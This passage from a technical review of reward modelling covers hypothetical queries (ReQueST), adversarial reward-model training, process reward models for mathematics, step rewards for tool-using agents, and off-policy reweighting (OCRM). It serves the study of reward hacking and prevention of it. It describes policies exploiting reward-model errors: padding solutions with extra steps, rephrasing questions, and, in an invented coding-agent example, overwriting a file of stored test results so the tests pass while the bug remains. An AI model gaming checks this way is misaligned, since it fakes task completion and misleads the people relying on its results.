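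The second task was to move across a square to a goal without entering a trap. During labelling, the agent started in the lower left corner and the trap was in the upper right. In the test, the agent started in the upper right and had to get round the trap. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The agents trained on real trajectories failed 75 per cent of the time, because their labellers had not seen the trap. ReQueST also found neutral states that the reward model scored too highly. The demonstrations used to initialise the model ran up and to the right into the goal, so it at first gave high scores to everything farther in that direction. The reward-maximising queries landed in the upper right corner, and the labeller marked them as neutral.

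This result is less impressive than the percentages suggest, because Reddy and colleagues built the navigation task as a sanity check in which unrealistic queries should do better. Each query showed a single step from the start to a new position. The agent moves less than 0.01 of the square's width in a step, so no realistic query could have shown the trap. With $\lambda=0$, a query could show the agent moving from the start to the trap in one step.

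Car Racing used the same starting conditions for labelling and testing, but ReQueST still did better, mostly because the real trajectories rarely left the road. The three tasks also differed in the best value of $\lambda$ and in which objectives mattered.

| Task | Start differs in the test | Best $\lambda$ | Objectives whose removal did most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Yes | Intermediate | Uncertainty, and novelty early on |
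| Navigation | Yes | 0 (only 0 and ∞ tried) | Uncertainty |
| Car Racing | No | ∞ | Low predicted reward |

Dropping the novelty queries from the digit task helped once there were enough labels, because these queries repeatedly covered the same few digits. In all three tasks, ReQueST needed fewer labels than random sampling from the same generative model, so the objectives helped beyond what the generator provided.

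### Hypothetical queries and labels near the policy

Hu and colleagues found that labelling states away from those the current policy visits did little to improve it, but Reddy and colleagues' method, ReQueST, benefited from such labels. The results differ mostly because Hu and colleagues kept collecting labels as the policy learned, in an environment that stayed the same, whereas Reddy and colleagues, in the digit and navigation tasks, fixed the reward model and then changed the starting states. No later label could then correct an error that the new starting states exposed.

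Another test by Reddy and colleagues supports this explanation. When they evaluated the digit and navigation reward models without changing the starting states, ReQueST did no better than labelling real states, and sometimes did worse. If only a quarter of the labels come from the final policy's distribution and the rest are on states it never visits, the coverage coefficient is 4 instead of 1. Those other labels are useful only if the agent later reaches the states they cover.

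Car Racing does not fully fit this account, because ReQueST did better there without any change in the starting states. One reason may be that its agent plans, so it needs a correct score for grass to reject a plan that crosses it, whereas the policies in Hu and colleagues' experiments learned from steps they had taken. The two studies also differ in their tasks and learning algorithms, and neither included the other's method. A decisive experiment would give both methods the same number of labels, then test each from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, both with labelling stopped and with it continuing.

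### Can people judge imagined states?

An unvisited state can be easy to judge. A picture of a car on the grass is clear to someone who has only seen cars on the road, and in the navigation task even an impossible jump is easy to label, because only the final position matters. Labelling is hard when the labeller can't tell what a query shows. In Car Racing, optimising the states freely produced incomprehensible clips even when $\lambda$ was high, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each query from a real state and restrict the search to actions and to different mixtures of the learned model's predictions. Even then, the fully realistic queries worked best.

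They suggest that people find unrealistic queries harder to interpret, but their labeller was a program. In the digit task, it assigned a digit to any image, however grainy, by comparing it with labelled examples. A person might have answered arbitrarily or refused to answer.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried ReQueST with human contractors. The agent sees a 3D arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the agent can fall off the edge of the arena. In the other, the distance between two blocks determines the reward an ordinary learner receives, and the agent must not touch the blocks.

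Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arenas, told to cover as much ground as possible and avoid anything unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues trained the model of the environment on the resulting 15,000 trajectories. One contractor then spent 8 hours sketching rewards for 500 imagined clips of random actions, and another 2 hours on 200 clips optimised for high or low predicted reward. Labelling therefore took about 6 per cent of the human time. The researchers didn't use uncertainty or novelty queries, and they optimised only the actions, as in Car Racing. When they used only a fraction of the sketches, the agent's performance levelled off after roughly 250 sketches.

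In the arenas with an edge, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard reinforcement learner, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All of the falls in ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. ReQueST's agent ate two of the three apples on average, while random actions got one and the standard learner, which had access to the true reward, got all three. In the arenas with blocks, the standard learner moved the blocks to give itself a permanently high reward, and only ReQueST could do the task.

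Rahtz and colleagues also removed every trajectory with an unsafe state, trained a new model of the environment and collected new sketches. The agent was about as safe as before. Labellers could apparently teach the agent to avoid the edge without ever seeing a fall, by rating clips lower when it came close. This depends on labellers being able to see the agent approach the danger. As a counterexample, they describe a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous.

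The imagined clips were good enough for this task, but not always clear. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes degraded into patches of colour. The instructions told labellers to give a frame a score of 0 if it was too blurry and −10 if the agent was too close to danger, so a blurry view of the edge would get 0, which is too high. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that most of the reward model's errors came from the poor images.

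It was also hard to tell in advance whether a reward model was ready. Its error on held-out sketches correlated poorly with the agent's performance, partly because the imagined clips did not represent the states that the deployed agent visited. Rahtz and colleagues eventually chose the reward model's training settings by running agents in the actual arena, and they acknowledge that a developer could not do this in a real-world application. They also did not compare imagined clips with the same number of labelled real clips. Their study is good evidence that people can give useful labels to hypothetical behaviour, but not that those labels are more useful than labels on real behaviour.

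### Searching for responses that a reward model overrates

A language model can write a response that no policy in training has produced, so generating hypothetical text requires no model of the environment. The harder part is finding responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to do this. Its reward is

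$$\hat r_1(x,y)-w\,\hat r_2(x,y),$$

where $\hat r_1$ is the reward model under test, $\hat r_2$ is a second reward model and $w$ is around 10. The policy earns this reward only if $\hat r_1$ scores the response above the starting policy's average for the prompt. It therefore learns to write responses that the first model scores well and the second scores very badly.

People don't have to label the results. Bukharin and colleagues keep the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, pair each with an ordinary response that the tested model scores above average, and mark the ordinary response as better. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer found failures.

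The automatic labels rely on the second reward model being right. Bukharin and colleagues checked this on three public reward models by having people judge 50 pairs for each. People preferred the ordinary response in 79 to 100 per cent of pairs, which supports the method but suggests that some automatic labels are wrong. Disagreement was a poor guide to the quality of ordinary responses, with a correlation of −0.05 with the gold reward, compared with −0.70 among responses from the adversarial policy.

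Policies trained on the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on conventional reward models. Their best gold reward in a synthetic test was only slightly higher, so the main gain was protection against over-optimisation. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the pairs were too alike.

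The search found responses quite different from those of ordinary over-optimised policies. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the optimal duration, the ranking was the reverse of the gold model's in only about 8 per cent of its test pairs, compared with almost all of the adversarial policy's pairs. The over-optimised policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adversarial training still delayed over-optimisation, so some of what the reward model learned from the extreme examples presumably carried over to the milder ones. As in Reddy and colleagues' tests, the reward model received no new labels once the final policy started training. Bukharin and colleagues did not compare their method with labelling that continues during training.

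Developers can also make the bad examples by rule or by editing existing ones:

- Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, alter responses automatically, for example by swapping words or inserting unrelated sentences, and penalise the reward model if an altered response scores higher than the original.
- *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator to turn correct reasoning steps into subtly wrong ones while the reward model learns to detect them.
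- *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model to find its own failures. Its text gives the amount of added data as 5 per cent, but its table of data-set sizes implies 10 per cent. An earlier method in the same table makes the data sets eight times larger.

Tamber and colleagues tested the effect on policies with 8 billion parameters. Another language model preferred the policy trained with the adversarially trained reward model in 46 per cent of comparisons, and the policy trained with the ordinary one in 40 to 43 per cent. The policies trained with the adversarially trained reward model also moved less far from their starting point. Accuracy on fixed preference benchmarks hardly changed, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the benefit. The gains were modest. After the reward model was trained on a combination of alterations, a long automated search could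 still edit a rejected response to score above the preferred one in 63 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the type of edit, compared with 93 to 99 per cent before. Training against one kind of alteration also often gave little protection against another.

*HARVE* (2026) edits a reward model without retraining it. It uses matched good and bad responses to find directions in the model's internal representations that are associated with the bad responses, then removes them from the final layer that computes the score. It reports better results on eight reward models than fine-tuning achieves, though this edit can only address patterns that the examples contain.

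None of these methods for text has a person judge each new response, which reduces human labelling but limits the errors they can find. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss a bad response if every reward model scores it highly. ReQueST's reward-maximising queries could uncover such an error because their labels don't come from the reward models. A developer could do the same for text by having people judge some of the highest-scoring responses, including those on which the reward models agree.

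## Which states need labels when the policy is a language model?

Bukharin and colleagues searched for responses that a reward model overrates, but they took the prompts as given. That is reasonable for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, because the user writes the prompt and the policy writes only the answer. A language model that solves a problem in steps partly writes its own states, since each step is added to the text it continues from. If it can also run commands and open web pages, its actions determine which files, pages and error messages it sees next. The more a policy controls its own states, the less a developer can learn from the prompts alone about which states need labels.

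### Single answers to fixed prompts

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard procedure in which people compare responses to one set of prompts and reinforcement learning uses a separate set. Tang and colleagues split the coverage coefficient into a part for prompts and a part for responses, and training changes only the response part. A developer can therefore deal with the prompts before training starts. If the labelled prompts are a random sample of those used in reinforcement learning, the prompt part stays at 1 throughout training.

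The prompts should also resemble those the finished model will receive. In experiments on competition mathematics, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) found that adding prompts improved a reward model, and adding responses improved it more. However, the prompts had to be relevant to the task, and making the responses more varied did not help.

### Partial solutions as states

For a mathematics problem solved in steps, *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) defines the state as the question $q$ followed by the steps so far, $s_t=[q;a_1;\dots;a_t]$. Such a partial solution is also called a *prefix*. Which prefixes occur depends on the policy. Write $\pi_{\text{lab}}$ for the policy that wrote the labelled solutions. If the problems are the same in labelling and training, the probability of a prefix of $h$ steps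 under the current policy $\pi$, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{lab}}$, is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{h}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_{i-1})}{\pi_{\text{lab}}(a_i\mid s_{i-1})}.$$

Suppose training makes each step of a solution 1.5 times as likely. The first four steps together are then about 5 times as likely as before, and the first twelve about 130 times. The old policy covers a prefix at least as well as it covers the worst-covered full solution that begins with it, because the prefix's ratio of new to old probability is an average of the ratios for all such solutions. Labels from an old policy therefore tend to stay useful for early steps after they have become unreliable for late ones.

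An *outcome reward model* gives one score to a finished solution, while a *process reward model* scores every step. A label on a bad second step applies to every solution that begins with the same two steps. A label that marks a long solution as wrong doesn't identify the mistake, so the reward model has to infer where it is. Such a label also adds little information on a hard problem, because most of a language model's solutions to it contain a mistake somewhere.

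### Convincing wrong solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an early large study of step labels, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) chose *convincing wrong-answer solutions* for people to check. These solutions reach a wrong final answer but get a high score from the current process reward model. A good reward model learns very little from solutions with obvious mistakes. A program can check the final answer, so the developer knows before paying anyone that the reward model has misjudged at least one step.

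The labels were collected in ten rounds. In each round, a model based on GPT-4 generated many solutions to every problem, the reward model ranked them, and people labelled the steps of the highest-ranked wrong ones as positive, negative or neutral. The reward model was then retrained on all the labels collected so far before the next round. The data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Only 13 per cent of the solutions in these rounds ended in a correct answer, but 74 per cent of the labelled steps were correct, so the reward model was still trained on many examples of good reasoning.

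To measure the benefit of this selection, Lightman and colleagues used their largest process reward model to label solutions in place of people, and trained smaller models on those labels. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80 per cent were the wrong ones it scored highest, and the rest were the highest-scoring of those remaining. Random selection needed about 2.6 times as many labels to reach the same performance. Retraining the selector between rounds was unstable and did not improve the results, so this small experiment does not support the repeated retraining used to build PRM800K.

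Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, so the policy never changed. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of many solutions from the same generator. This search fails when the reward model picks a convincing wrong solution, and those were the solutions they had labelled. Their large reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it scored 72.9 per cent, against 63.8 per cent for an outcome reward model, which is evidence that it still works when the prompts change modestly. Neither result shows how well it would judge solutions from a policy trained to maximise its reward.

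### Prefixes that contain a mistake

In those ten rounds, labellers stopped at the first wrong step. This saved effort and made the comparison with outcome labels fairer, because the only extra information step labels gave about a wrong solution was where the mistake was. But the data has no labels for what a policy does after a mistake.

That gap matters for a policy that backtracks after mistakes. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, point out that a wrong step can contribute to the final answer by ruling out an approach. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. If nine good steps get 0.95 each and one abandoned attempt gets 0.05, the solution scores 0.03, even if the policy corrected itself at once and the answer is right. Training on that score would make the policy less likely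 to try uncertain steps or to state that a step was wrong. To prevent this, the labelled prefixes need to include some where the policy corrected a mistake and some where it continued without correcting one.

### Labels made by completing the solution

Human step labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with automatic ones. A language model called the *completer* continues a partial solution to the end several times, eight in the paper's experiments, and a program checks each final answer. The *hard* label marks the latest step as good if at least one completion is correct, and the *soft* label is the share of completions that are correct. OmegaPRM, a later method, uses binary search to find the first mistake in a long solution, so it tests about 4 prefixes of a 16-step solution instead of 16.

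A person who marks a step as correct is judging the step. A completion label measures something else, which is whether this particular completer can reach the right answer from there. If the completer succeeds with probability $q$, the hard label is good with probability

$$1-(1-q)^8.$$

With invented success rates, a weak and a strong completer make opposite errors on the same two steps.

| Step | Completer | Success rate $q$ | Chance of the label "good" |
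|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in a hard problem | Weak | 5% | 34% |
| Correct, in a hard problem | Strong | 60% | 99.9% |
| Wrong, but repairable | Weak | 0.5% | 4% |
| Wrong, but repairable | Strong | 30% | 94% |

The weak completer labels most of the correct steps as wrong because it cannot finish the problem, and the strong one labels most of the wrong steps as correct because it can work around them. Using more completions makes it worse at catching wrong steps. When Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand, the hard labels were 86 per cent accurate with four completions and less accurate with more.

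A completion label can also go out of date even though the state hasn't changed. Suppose the labels come from an early policy completing its own solutions, and it never succeeds after a certain clever substitution. The reward model learns to give that substitution a low score. After further training, the policy could finish the problem from there, but the old label still marks the step as bad. Labeling by completions therefore requires a suitable completer as well as the right prefixes.

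Wang and colleagues' own results show a reward model falling behind its policy. They used their process reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter policy based on the open model Mistral, which raised the policy's accuracy on the MATH set of competition problems from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent. Before and after that training, they also used the reward model to pick the best of 256 solutions, and compared its choices with a simple majority vote on the final answer.

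| Problems | Policy | Majority vote | Reward model's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| School (GSM8K) | Before training | 83.9% | 87.1% |
| School (GSM8K) | After training | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| Competition (MATH500) | Before training | 35.1% | 37.3% |
| Competition (MATH500) | After training | 42.3% | 41.1% |

The reward model's lead shrank on the school problems, and on the competition problems it fell behind. Wang and colleagues conclude that the initial reward model was not good enough to supervise the stronger policy. It is unclear from their results whether the cause was unfamiliar prefixes, outdated completion labels or a better majority vote. Relabelling the old prefixes with the trained policy as completer would help to separate these explanations.

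### A separate policy for measuring progress

It might seem best to let the policy in training complete its own solutions, so that the labels always match its current ability. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue against this. They reward a step for *progress*, the change it makes in the chance of reaching a correct answer, and measure that chance with a separate *prover* policy $\mu$:

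$$A^{\mu}(s,a)=Q^{\mu}(s,a)-V^{\mu}(s).$$

$V^{\mu}(s)$ is the prover's chance of success from the current prefix $s$, and $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ is its chance after adding step $a$. The policy trains on the progress from each step, $Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$, together with a check of the final answer. If the prover were the policy, the progress term would be redundant, because ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers already credits each step with the change in the policy's chance of success.

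A good prover has to tell the policy's steps apart. One way to make a prover is to give the policy $K$ attempts and count a success if any is correct, which turns a success rate of $q$ into $1-(1-q)^K$. Suppose a useful step raises the policy's own success rate from 5 to 15 per cent.

| Attempts $K$ | Success before the step | Success after it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
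| 4 | 19% | 48% | 29 points |
| 32 | 81% | 99% | 19 points |
| 128 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 points |

A prover given 128 attempts almost always succeeds, so no step seems to matter. No step seems to matter to a hopeless prover's results either, because it fails before and after every step. The prover must also mostly agree with the policy about which steps are better, or its signal will conflict with the signal from final answers. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success, rather than by how much the step raised that chance, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after any number of rephrasings, so each one got a high score.

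In reinforcement learning with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, progress rewards gave over 7 per cent higher accuracy than outcome rewards alone, and matched their accuracy about six times faster. The best prover for both sizes of policy was the 2-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on mathematics problems but before reinforcement learning. The policy became stronger than this prover within a few updates, but the fixed reward model trained on the prover's completions continued to help. Setlur and colleagues expect that updating the prover during training would help further, but did not test this.

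This result seems to conflict with the evidence for labelling the latest policy's behaviour. That is probably partly because the final answer is checked, which limits how much a policy can gain from a misjudged step. Also, Setlur and colleagues' argument for using a different policy applies to the policy that completes the labelled prefixes, not the one that writes them. Their prover did both, but their argument doesn't require this, and a developer could take prefixes from the current policy and have a separate prover complete them.

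With a fixed number of completions, testing more prefixes means testing each one fewer times. A developer with 10,000 completions could test 1,250 prefixes eight times each or 5,000 prefixes twice each. At a true success rate of 50 per cent, the standard error of each estimate would be 18 percentage points with eight completions and 35 with two. Setlur and colleagues found that sampling more solutions, and so covering more prefixes, worked better on a small budget, while completing each prefix more often worked better on a larger one.

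### Whose labels are accurate

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that completions are the wrong source of labels for a model meant to judge whether a step is correct, because they measure future success. The paper compares process reward models trained on labels from completions, from a 72-billion-parameter language model, and from humans. The first two sets of labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, and the human labels came from PRM800K. In one test, each reward model picked the best of eight solutions, and the pick was graded by its final answer. In the other, ProcessBench, each model had to find the first wrong step, if any, and was given an F1 score that combined its accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

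| Source of labels | Samples | Best of eight | Finding the first error (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. A majority vote over the eight solutions scored 66.2 per cent, so none of the reward models was worth using for selection. The reward models differ little in selection and much more in finding errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step, which become more common as problems get harder. A test graded by final answers does not penalise a reward model for missing the flaw, but may penalise it for rejecting the solution because of the flaw.

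These results complicate Wang and colleagues' explanation of why their automatic labels beat PRM800K. They attributed it partly to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4 instead of the LLaMA models they were testing, although their own data set was also four times larger. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the human labels covered only another developer's solutions to MATH problems, but the reward model trained on them scored 44.3 on a set of much harder problems, against 19.8 for the one trained on labels from completions. Accurate labels on another developer's solutions were therefore better for finding errors than inaccurate labels on solutions from Qwen's own models. This doesn't settle which labels are better for reinforcement learning, where training will push the policy toward prefixes that the reward model misjudges.

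To fix this, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the completions and the judge agreed on where its first error was. This kept about 40 per cent of the data, and training on it worked as well as training on the full set with the judge's labels. But the filter also changes the distribution of labelled states. It probably discards many of the hardest prefixes, because two imperfect labellers disagree on those, and a strong policy may visit such prefixes often.

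### Updating the step scores during training

Cui and colleagues estimate that labelling steps by completion needs about ten times as many samples as labelling finished solutions, too many to repeat throughout training. Their method, PRIME, gets step scores from outcome labels alone. The reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for a token is

$$r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

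where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model and $\beta$ a constant. A token to which the reward model gives a probability of 0.6 and the reference model 0.2 earns $1.1\beta$. The logarithms add up to a score for the whole solution, so training can fit that total to the verdict on the final answer and read the scores for single tokens off the same model.

In PRIME, an answer checker labels every batch of solutions from the current policy, and the labels update both the reward model and the policy, so the labelled solutions are always recent. Cui and colleagues report that, on hard mathematics problems, PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient as training on outcome rewards alone and improved performance by 6.9 per cent. They say that updating the reward model was essential, but this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the updates because PRIME also adds token-level rewards.

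Fresh outcome labels do not guarantee accurate scores for single steps. Zhang and colleagues tested two process reward models that Cui and colleagues had trained in this implicit way, and both scored about 31 on finding the first error, well below the model trained on human labels. Evidently a reward model can speed up training without reliably locating mistakes. Such a model may also gain little from better step labels, since *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that adding Math-Shepherd's labels did not improve results further.

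A policy can also increase its total reward by adding unnecessary steps. If a process reward model scores three steps 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 1.9. Adding ten unnecessary steps scored 0.9 each would raise it to 10.9. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a method that concentrates the reward on the lowest-scoring step, so padding gains almost nothing. *VeriGate* (2026) cautions more generally against using process reward models as the main reward, because policies trained on them can exploit systematic errors without reasoning any better.

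### Files, pages and errors

For an agent that uses tools, the probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and the environment's responses. If the tools behave the same way in labelling and training, the response probabilities cancel in the coverage ratio, leaving the same product of policy ratios as for partial solutions. The problem is harder for agents partly because their trajectories can be much longer and because one command can fill the state with thousands of words that no language model wrote. A website may also have changed since the labelled trajectories were collected, in which case the response probabilities no longer cancel.

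Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that miscalculates dates. A test compares the program's output with a file of stored correct results. Labellers have judged 400 trajectories sampled from the policy before reinforcement learning, and the test passed only when the agent had repaired the function. The reward model has learned to give high scores when the test passes. Here are invented probabilities for three of the agent's early choices, each conditional on the choices before it.

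| Choice | Before training | After training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the stored results instead of opening the function | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Open the file of stored results | 10% | 70% | 7 |
| Overwrite it with the program's current output | 5% | 90% | 18 |
| All three | 0.05% | 50% | 1,008 |

None of the three choices was extremely rare at first, but there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 400 labelled trajectories contains all three. After the third choice, every test passes and the function is still wrong. The agent then reads a success message, writes a summary of its repair and perhaps moves on to other functions, whose tests rely on the same corrupted file. These later states are all outside the labelled set. To cover them, somebody would have had to label trajectories in which the tests passed for the wrong reason. More prompts about date functions would not have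 helped, because the task was already familiar.

Labelling single actions is harder here than in mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether an agent's action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. They can complete the trajectory many times, as in Math-Shepherd, but they first have to restore the files and programs to their earlier state, and they cannot recall an email that the agent has already sent. The estimate is also only as good as the final check. If that check is the visible test suite, every completion from the overwritten file will pass and the overwriting will get a perfect label. A hidden test with its own stored results would give the overwriting a bad label.

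*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea behind PRIME to agents, including one that shops on a simulated website. It compares two whole trajectories for the same task and scores an action by

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)},$$

where $o_{1:t}$ is everything the agent has observed so far and $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the policy from just before the current update. Because the score depends on the full history, the same command can be good after one error message and bad after another. Using comparisons also removes PRIME's restriction to tasks with a simple right-or-wrong outcome. If both trajectories overwrite the stored results, however, the comparison says little about overwriting.

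*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* avoids a learned step score by checking each operation against a contract derived from its input and output types. This check needs no labels and works in new states. It could catch an agent passing a date to a tool that takes a file name, but it would not catch one overwriting the stored results, because that operation is well-formed.

A developer can test whether a reward model for agents can supervise a stronger policy by repeating Wang and colleagues' comparison on tool-use tasks. The developer freezes the reward model, collects trajectories on the same tasks from the policy that supplied its labels and from a stronger one, and has people judge both sets without seeing the scores. The developer should measure accuracy separately for early and late states, because the product of ratios grows with every action. If accuracy falls only in late states,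 the labels for early states are still usable. The mathematics results give reason to expect some loss, and probably a larger one for agents, since a stronger agent reaches files and pages that the weaker one never opened.

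## What can be done when no new labels are available?

A developer may have spent the labelling budget, or may be working from comparisons that someone else collected. The policy can still produce as many trajectories as the available compute allows, but nobody will label them. Remedies either refit the reward model to the old labels so that it is more accurate on the states the policy now visits, or keep the policy near the states that people labelled.

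### Giving old comparisons new weights

*Importance weighting* makes a labelled comparison count for more if the current policy would be likely to produce it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies this to language models in a method called OCRM. If $\pi_{\text{lab}}$ is the policy that wrote the labelled responses and $\pi$ is the current policy, the weight of a pair of responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$ is

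$$w(x,y,y')=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{lab}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{lab}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

The labeller's choice does not appear, because its probability depends only on the two responses and not on which policy wrote them.

Suppose the old policy gave two summaries of the same post probabilities of 1 and 4 in a million, and the current policy gives them 6 and 2 in a million. The pair's weight is then (6 × 2)/(1 × 4) = 3. If both summaries in another pair have become a fifth as likely, that pair's weight is 0.04, and the first pair counts 75 times as much. Training multiplies the penalty for each comparison by its weight. On average, the weighted penalty over the old pairs equals the unweighted penalty over pairs from the current policy.

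Reweighting the existing labels matters most when the reward model is too simple to fit all responses at once. In the paper's toy problem, the policy picks a point in a square, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward model has only four hidden units. With one reward model throughout, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Reweighting the same labels after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the best possible reward in three rounds.

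Large weights make the fit noisy. If 999 pairs have a weight of 1 and one pair has a weight of 1,000, the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over four pairs. The paper's error bound shows the same cost. Let $L_\pi$ be the average penalty on pairs from the current policy, $\tilde r$ the reward model fitted with weights, and $r^\star$ the best reward model the network could represent for those pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

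$$L_\pi(\tilde r)-L_\pi(r^\star)\;\le\;4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W\,C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $W$ is the largest weight, $N$ the number of pairs, $C$ the largest possible penalty for one pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ a measure of how easily the network could fit random answers. Both terms typically shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, so doubling the largest weight takes four times as many labels to offset.

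For language models, $W$ can quickly become too large for the bound to be useful. With the 278,496 pairs used in the experiments, $C=1$ and 95 per cent confidence, the second term is about $0.005W$, so the bound is useless once the largest weight passes 200. A policy that makes every token in two 50-token summaries 6 per cent more likely gives the pair a weight of $1.06^{100}$, or about 339.

OCRM therefore flattens the weights, which brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove. It divides by a mixture of the two policies' probabilities, with 90 per cent from the old policy, and raises the result to the power of 0.001.

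### Retraining the reward model in stages

Ideally, the reward model would change after every update to the policy, but that would take far too much computing. OCRM instead works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs, and train the policy on it for 100,000 samples.
2. Compute the weight of every labelled pair under the new policy.
3. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs with these weights.
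4. Reset the value function, which had learned to predict the old rewards.
5. Train the policy for another 100,000 samples, with a KL penalty measured from the policy at the end of the previous stage.

The last step changes the reference policy in the KL penalty from $\pi_{\text{lab}}$ to the latest policy. The penalty normally keeps the trained policy close to $\pi_{\text{lab}}$, where the first reward model was most accurate. If the reweighted model is most accurate near the latest policy, it makes sense to keep the trained policy close to that one instead.

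The main experiments measured how often a gold reward model preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

| Policy and task | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
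| Pythia 1B, short chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the others is a single run. The gains are large on summaries and 2 to 4 points on chat. On the 1B model, three stages took only 19 per cent longer than standard training.

### How much do the weights contribute?

OCRM changes several things at once. A separate set of single runs on summaries with Pythia 1B takes some of them apart.

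| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| Value function reset, nothing else changed | 60.0% |
| KL reference moved, original reward model kept | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference added 7.9 points without changing the reward model. Everything else added 1.1 points if the fair comparison is with two stages, or 4.2 if it is with three. In the main experiments, the three runs of each version had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points, so a difference of 1.1 points between single runs is no evidence of a real effect, and a difference of 4.2 is only weak evidence.

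The size of the weights is another reason for doubt. Under the mixture rule no ratio can exceed 10, and $10^{0.001}$ is 1.0023, so no pair's weight can be more than 0.23 per cent above normal. Weights can fall further, but even if every token in two 50-token summaries became 2.7 times less likely, the pair's weight would still be 0.90. The weights of the two pairs in the earlier example should differ by a factor of 75, but after flattening they differ by 0.4 per cent. The paper suggests that the exponent roughly gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. For a response of 106 tokens, the longest in the chat task, that would take an exponent of 1/106, or 0.0094, so the weights in the experiments were flatter than the geometric mean would make them.

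In two-stage runs with another version of Pythia 1B, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 per cent, against 64.4 per cent for standard training. If the weights caused this improvement, stronger ones should have made a visible difference, but the win rates show no trend over a thirtyfold range of exponents. The runs lacked a control with an exponent of zero, which would retrain the reward model on the same labels without weights. Retraining alone could help, because a new network makes somewhat different random errors, and a policy that has learned to exploit the old network's errors would lose that advantage.

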